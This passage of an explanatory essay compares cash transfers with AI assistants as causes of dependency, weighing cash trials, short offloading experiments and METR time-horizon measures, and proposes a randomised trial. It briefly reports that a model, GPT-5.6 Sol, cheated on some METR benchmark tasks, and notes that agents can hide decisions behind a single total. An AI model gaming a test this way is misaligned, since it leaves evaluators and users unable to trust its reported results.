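The trader's approval of a result is weak evidence that she chose it. If she would have been equally happy with oil at $2.30 or $2.60, her approval can't show who decided between them. The assistant may also have changed her aims. If it persuades her that growth matters most, she will judge its plan for a second stall by that standard and be pleased. The high ratings in the Anthropic study and the extra confidence in Shaw and Nave's experiment also give reason not to rely on how people feel about the help. The same caution applies to cash recipients who say they feel in control.

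A better test would record people's goals before they get any help and then vary the advice at random, much as Shaw and Nave varied whether the AI was right. Suppose 200 traders first rank growth, steady income and free time. Half then get an assistant that leans towards expansion, and the rest get one that leans towards saving. If 60 in the first group open a second stall and 35 in the second, the difference in advice accounts for about 25 decisions in every hundred. If equal numbers expand in both groups, and most of those traders ranked growth first, people are using the assistant to pursue their own goals.

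Researchers could run a similar test with money by giving everyone $1,000 but calling it an expansion grant for half and a savings grant for the rest. They could then compare how far money steers people with how far AI does, which they can't do by comparing chatbot ratings with a budgeting survey.

People can change their minds on an assistant's advice without losing control of the choice. If the assistant points out that a second stall would leave the trader no evenings with her daughter, and she drops the plan, the assistant may have helped her see what she wanted all along. Researchers could ask her months later to explain her decision without the assistant's help and say whether she stands by it. They could also look for suggestions she turned down and ask her why.

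However, these questions would miss some people. In the Anthropic study, most users who appeared to have acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. The random comparison could detect such an influence on a group even if no one in it had noticed.

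## Which evidence answers which question about dependency

To tell the trader whether the $1,000 or the assistant is more likely to make her dependent, a researcher would first need to know what she is afraid of losing. Cash trials provide evidence about whether she would work less, but almost none about whether she would forget how to set a price.

| Meaning of dependency | Cash trials | Short AI experiments | Long-term automation |
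|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Measured: jobs, hours, use of time. Not measured: persistence at a hard task | Measured: skipped problems, over a few minutes. Not measured: effort at paid work | Measured: how often pilots' minds wandered. Not measured: whether people gave up sooner |
| Less skill | Measured: pay and profits, which depend on much else. Not measured: performance at any particular task | Measured: unaided test scores, mostly at once. Not measured: skills people had practised for years | Measured: experts' unaided performance. Not measured, in most studies: similar experts who never had the machine |
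| Less choosing for oneself | Measured: plans, budgets, spending. Not measured: who influenced recipients' goals | Measured: acceptance of wrong answers. Not measured: choice of goals, since researchers set them | Not measured: pilots' and doctors' goals mostly come with the job |
| Greater harm if help stops | Measured: spending and work after some payments ended. Not measured: life after decades of payments | Measured: scores just after the assistant went. Not measured: lost income, time to recover | Measured: pilots' errors with systems off, doctors' results after losing AI. Not measured: the cost over a career |

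The evidence on choice is the thinnest. The study of conversations with Claude looked at real decisions, but it wasn't an experiment, so it can't provide the missing evidence about cause.

### Why offloading studies ask the right question

People who worry about AI dependency think it comes from the assistant doing work a person would otherwise have done. Cash trials don't vary who does the work. In the OpenResearch trial, participants with jobs did their own work, whether they received $1,000 a month or $50. Because nothing replaced their effort, most recipients should have kept their skills whether help that replaces effort erodes skill or is harmless. The results therefore can't show which is true, and a larger cash trial couldn't either.

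Offloading experiments do vary who does the thinking. Liu and colleagues suggest two causes, a changed sense of how long a task should take and less knowledge of one's own abilities, and both could also affect someone running a market stall. The researchers think the first reinforces itself, because each time people hand over a task, working alone feels harder, which makes them more likely to hand over the next one. If so, a ten-minute experiment will understate the effect over a year.

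It could also overstate it. Suppose each session with the assistant costs the trader six percentage points on an unaided test, the gap in the second fractions experiment, and she has one session a day. If the loss disappears overnight, she is never more than six points down. If half of it remains the next morning, the losses build up and level off at 12 points. If nine-tenths remains, they level off at 60 points, which is most of the 77% that people without the assistant scored. The experiment is compatible with all three, because nobody retook the test the next day. The chess trial and the 45-day study suggest that some losses last.

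In the experiments, the researchers also chose what the assistant would help with, and the participants didn't need to be good at fractions. The trader would choose for herself. She might hand over the letters she doesn't enjoy writing and keep doing the pricing because she likes it, which would protect the skill she cares about. But she might equally hand over whatever she finds hardest, which may be where she has the most to learn.

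### What cash trials can still contribute

Cash trials run long enough to show how effects on well-being and work change over time. Vivalt and colleagues found that the fall in recipients' income grew over the three years, while the early gain in well-being had mostly disappeared by the second year. A trial that ended after a few months would have found happier recipients and a smaller effect on work. There is no reason to expect first impressions of an AI assistant to be more reliable.

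Cash trials also offer some of the best clues to what people do when help frees some of their time, because recipients could use it as they liked. They shifted towards leisure in the American trial and towards self-employment in Kenya. But an AI assistant may free different hours than cash does. Participants in the fractions experiment could only solve a problem, ask for the answer or skip it. They couldn't spend the minutes they saved on anything else, so the experiment can't test Whitehead's idea that people should save their thinking for what matters.

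Help that raises people's income also has an income effect, whatever form the help takes. Suppose the AI assistant increases the trader's profit from $1.00 to $1.20 an hour. She can then make her usual $60 a week in fifty hours instead of sixty. Cash trials help predict how much of that gain she would take as free time, although the higher hourly profit also gives her a reason to keep working.

So findings about cash apply to AI help only where it resembles cash. They can help forecast how much the trader will work, but not whether she will keep her skill at pricing, because the cash recipients who kept working also kept practising.

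The studies of long-term automation have some of the strengths of both. Machines replaced people's effort for years, in jobs where mistakes matter. Because these studies lack random assignment, they are most useful as a check on the short experiments. The pilots' trouble with navigation fits the experiments' results. But airlines train pilots before giving them the computer, and make them rehearse some failures afterwards. Nobody will do this for the trader, so she could fare worse than the pilots.

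### Why 5–6% and 0.19 cannot be ranked

The American payments lowered recipients' hours and income by 5–6%. The assistant in the second fractions experiment lowered test scores by 0.19 standard deviations. The sizes of these effects can't be compared directly because they are on different scales.

The first is a percentage of the control group's average. The second is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. Those with the assistant solved 71% of the test problems and those without it solved 77%, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point gap by 34 gives 0.18, or 0.19 using the unrounded figures.

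Converting both effects to the same scale doesn't settle which is larger, because the answer can depend on the scale. Test scores fell by about 8% of the control group's average, so in percentage terms the assistant's effect looks larger. In standard deviations, the size of the fall in hours also depends on how much people's hours vary. Suppose people work 30 hours a week on average and the payments reduce that by 1.5 hours, or 5%. If the standard deviation is 20 hours, the effect is 0.075 and the assistant's still looks larger. If people work similar hours and the standard deviation is only 6, the effect is 0.25 and cash's looks larger, even though the reduction in hours is the same.

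The test also had only three problems, so luck had a large influence on each person's score. This increases the spread of scores and makes the standardised difference smaller, which means the same loss of ability could produce a larger difference on a longer test. The estimate of 0.19 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.36.

Even a perfect conversion between the two results would compare unlike things. The cash result covers three years, and the AI result covers a few minutes. Nobody knows how many minutes of AI help would be equivalent to $1,000 a month. Some cash recipients also wanted to work less and got something they valued in exchange for the lost income, whereas getting worse at fractions has no obvious benefit. A fair ranking would need to measure the same outcome for both kinds of help, such as what people can earn a year after the help ends.

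### Chat assistants and agents that work for hours

Participants in the first fractions experiment spent about 13 minutes on 15 problems, or less than a minute per problem. The assistant therefore replaced very little effort at a time. AI agents can now do much longer tasks.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a "time horizon" to measure how long a task an AI can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. When an agent with a ten-hour horizon solves a task of that length, it replaces ten hours of a person's work, which matters for dependency even if the agent finishes much faster.

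In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so it had little basis for measuring longer horizons.

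METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

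The hours are rough estimates. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of improvement held up well, but that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 11.3 hours could be anything from about 5 to 26. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests imply, because real work is messier. But even an agent trusted with only one hour of bookkeeping would replace sixty times as much effort as an answer to a one-minute problem.

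Longer tasks can also hide more decisions from the trader. When she asks for one price, she sees that price. An agent that spends the equivalent of a working day on her accounts might make a hundred small decisions and show her only a total, so she loses both the practice and the chance to object along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also makes it harder to argue that people remain independent as long as they direct their help, because a good total is no evidence that the agent reached it honestly.

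If agents stay weak at judgement, the trader will still have to decide whether to open a second stall, which would preserve some of her practice at making decisions. But she learns much of what she knows about her customers by doing the routine work, so she may judge less well once an agent does it. Experiments on chat assistants can't show which effect is stronger.

Experimenters could easily close some of this gap by giving people AI help with half-hour tasks and seeing whether the losses grow. They could use much the same models, because Fithian found that software tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes.

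### Abundance for everyone, for good

Some people expect AI to create so much wealth that everyone could have a generous income without working, but nobody has tested anything like this. Alaska pays every resident and the Kenyan trial pays whole villages for twelve years, but both pay far too little to count as a generous income. Lottery winners may be rich for life, but they live among people who still work.

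These features may matter more in combination than separately. A recipient in Dallas who stops working still has friends with jobs, and may feel some pressure to find a new job. If none of her friends worked, that pressure might disappear, or people might develop other sources of motivation. Prices and wages would also change if everyone received the money, and a trial with 1,000 recipients can't reproduce that.

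Universal payments could also leave people more exposed if the payments stopped. Workers have some bargaining power because others need their work. People whose work nobody needed would have little to bargain with if a government or company decided to cut their payments. They could be dependent in this sense even if they were energetic, skilled and free to choose.

A similar problem arises when everyone uses AI help. In all the experiments, anyone who lost a skill had people around them who still had it. If the assistant fails, the trader can ask her sister to price the oil. But if the whole market has used assistants for twenty years, perhaps nobody there can price oil unaided or teach her to do it again. Tests of individuals would miss this, because each person's loss might be small and the harm would come from everyone having lost the same skill.

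### A trial of cash, AI, both or neither

Researchers can't give a whole country permanent abundance, but they could compare money and AI help directly. They could recruit market traders and randomly offer them cash, an AI assistant, both or neither for a year. All the traders would take tests without the assistant at the start and end of that year. The researchers would then stop the cash and AI help and follow everyone for another year.

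Researchers cannot withdraw a lump sum once the trader has spent it on stock. The cash should arrive monthly, perhaps $1,000 in twelve payments of about $83, so that the cash and the AI help can end on the same day. However, people who want to start a business may do better with a lump sum. After the final test, the researchers could offer participants who got no help their choice of either kind.

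They would need to measure four things in every group:

- effort: weekly hours, and how long people keep trying at a hard pricing problem that earns them money if they solve it
- skill: setting prices from a pile of invoices, which traders already know how to do, and writing a short business plan, which many have never done
- choice: how people rank growth, steady income and free time before they get any help, and whether their later decisions fit that ranking or they can explain why they changed their minds
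- recovery: profits, hours and test scores a week, three months and a year after the help stops, compared with those of people who never had it.

If the first position is right, traders who had the assistant should do worse on the skill tests than those who didn't, and cash should make little difference. If the loss vanished within a week, the cause would look more like annoyance or low effort than a lost skill. If those traders' prices were still poor a year later, they would have good reason to avoid that kind of help.

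The number of people the trial needs depends on which comparison matters most. The table is based on four groups of equal size, an assumed effect of 0.2 standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting it, and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Question | People needed in all four groups |
|---|---|
| Does AI help change the outcome, on average across people with and without cash? | About 790 |
| Do people with only AI do better or worse than people with only cash? | About 1,570 |
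| Does cash change the effect of AI help? | About 3,140 |

For the first question, researchers can compare everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't, which takes about 393 people on each side. For the second, they can use only two of the four groups, so each of those groups needs about 393 people. The third is about an interaction, meaning that the effect of one kind of help depends on whether people have the other. Researchers have to estimate the effect of AI separately for people with and without cash, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half the sample, and the difference includes the uncertainty in both, so the trial has to be four times as large as for the first question.

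Assuming an interaction of 0.2 is also optimistic. If AI lowered skill by 0.2 standard deviations among people without cash and by 0.1 among people with it, the interaction would be 0.1, and the trial would need about 12,560 people to detect it.

These numbers assume that nobody drops out. If 96% of participants took the final tests, the response rate in the OpenResearch trial's last main survey, the study would need to enroll about 3,270 people instead of 3,140. If 37% dropped out, the average for the American pilots, it would need nearly 5,000, and the results might also be biased. The transfers would be fairly cheap. Giving $1,000 each to half of 3,140 people would cost $1.57 million, whereas OpenResearch's larger payments came to $36 million over three years.

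A harder problem is that people can get AI elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the traders who are offered the assistant use AI, but so do 30% of the others. The difference in use is only 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.2 among users would shrink to about 0.1 in the comparison between groups. Answering the simplest question in the table would then require about 3,140 people instead of 790. The researchers would have to record what other AI people used, and the withdrawal phase would work only if most people who lost the assistant didn't immediately switch to another chatbot. If nearly everyone did switch, that would be evidence that losing one assistant does little harm.

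### GiveDirectly's planned comparison

GiveDirectly may be the first organisation to come close to running such a trial. It plans to compare cash alone with cash plus its chatbot and judge the result by economic outcomes. In June 2026 it was still testing different prompts to shape the chatbot's answers and had begun a second pilot in Malawi. It gave no start date or sample size for the main comparison. It said it wouldn't expand the chatbot unless economic outcomes improved meaningfully, even if recipients liked it.

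That is a sensible test for a charity that wants to know whether the chatbot is worth paying for. But it can't test GiveDirectly's own hypothesis that cash and information are complements, because no group gets only the chatbot. In the earlier example, GiveDirectly would compare the trader's $5 gain from cash alone with her $9 gain from both, and find that the chatbot added $4. To learn whether the cash made the chatbot more useful, it would also need to know the gain from the chatbot alone. If that gain were $4 instead of $1, the chatbot would add the same amount with or without the cash.

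Economic outcomes also wouldn't show whether the trader had become dependent. Her profit could rise by $4 because she has learned to price her goods or because she copies a figure from the chatbot every morning. Only in the second case would she be in trouble if the chatbot closed. Measuring profits could also miss benefits outside business, such as advice about a sick child.

GiveDirectly could answer more of these questions with modest additions to its trial. It could test a sample of recipients on pricing or planning without their phones, before and after the trial. It could also pause the chatbot for a randomly chosen half of its users and see whose profits fell. Recipients have agreed that staff may review their conversations, so researchers could count how often people ask for a hint and how often they ask for the whole answer. Since GiveDirectly is already comparing prompts, one version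 could have the chatbot ask the trader what her oil cost before suggesting a price.
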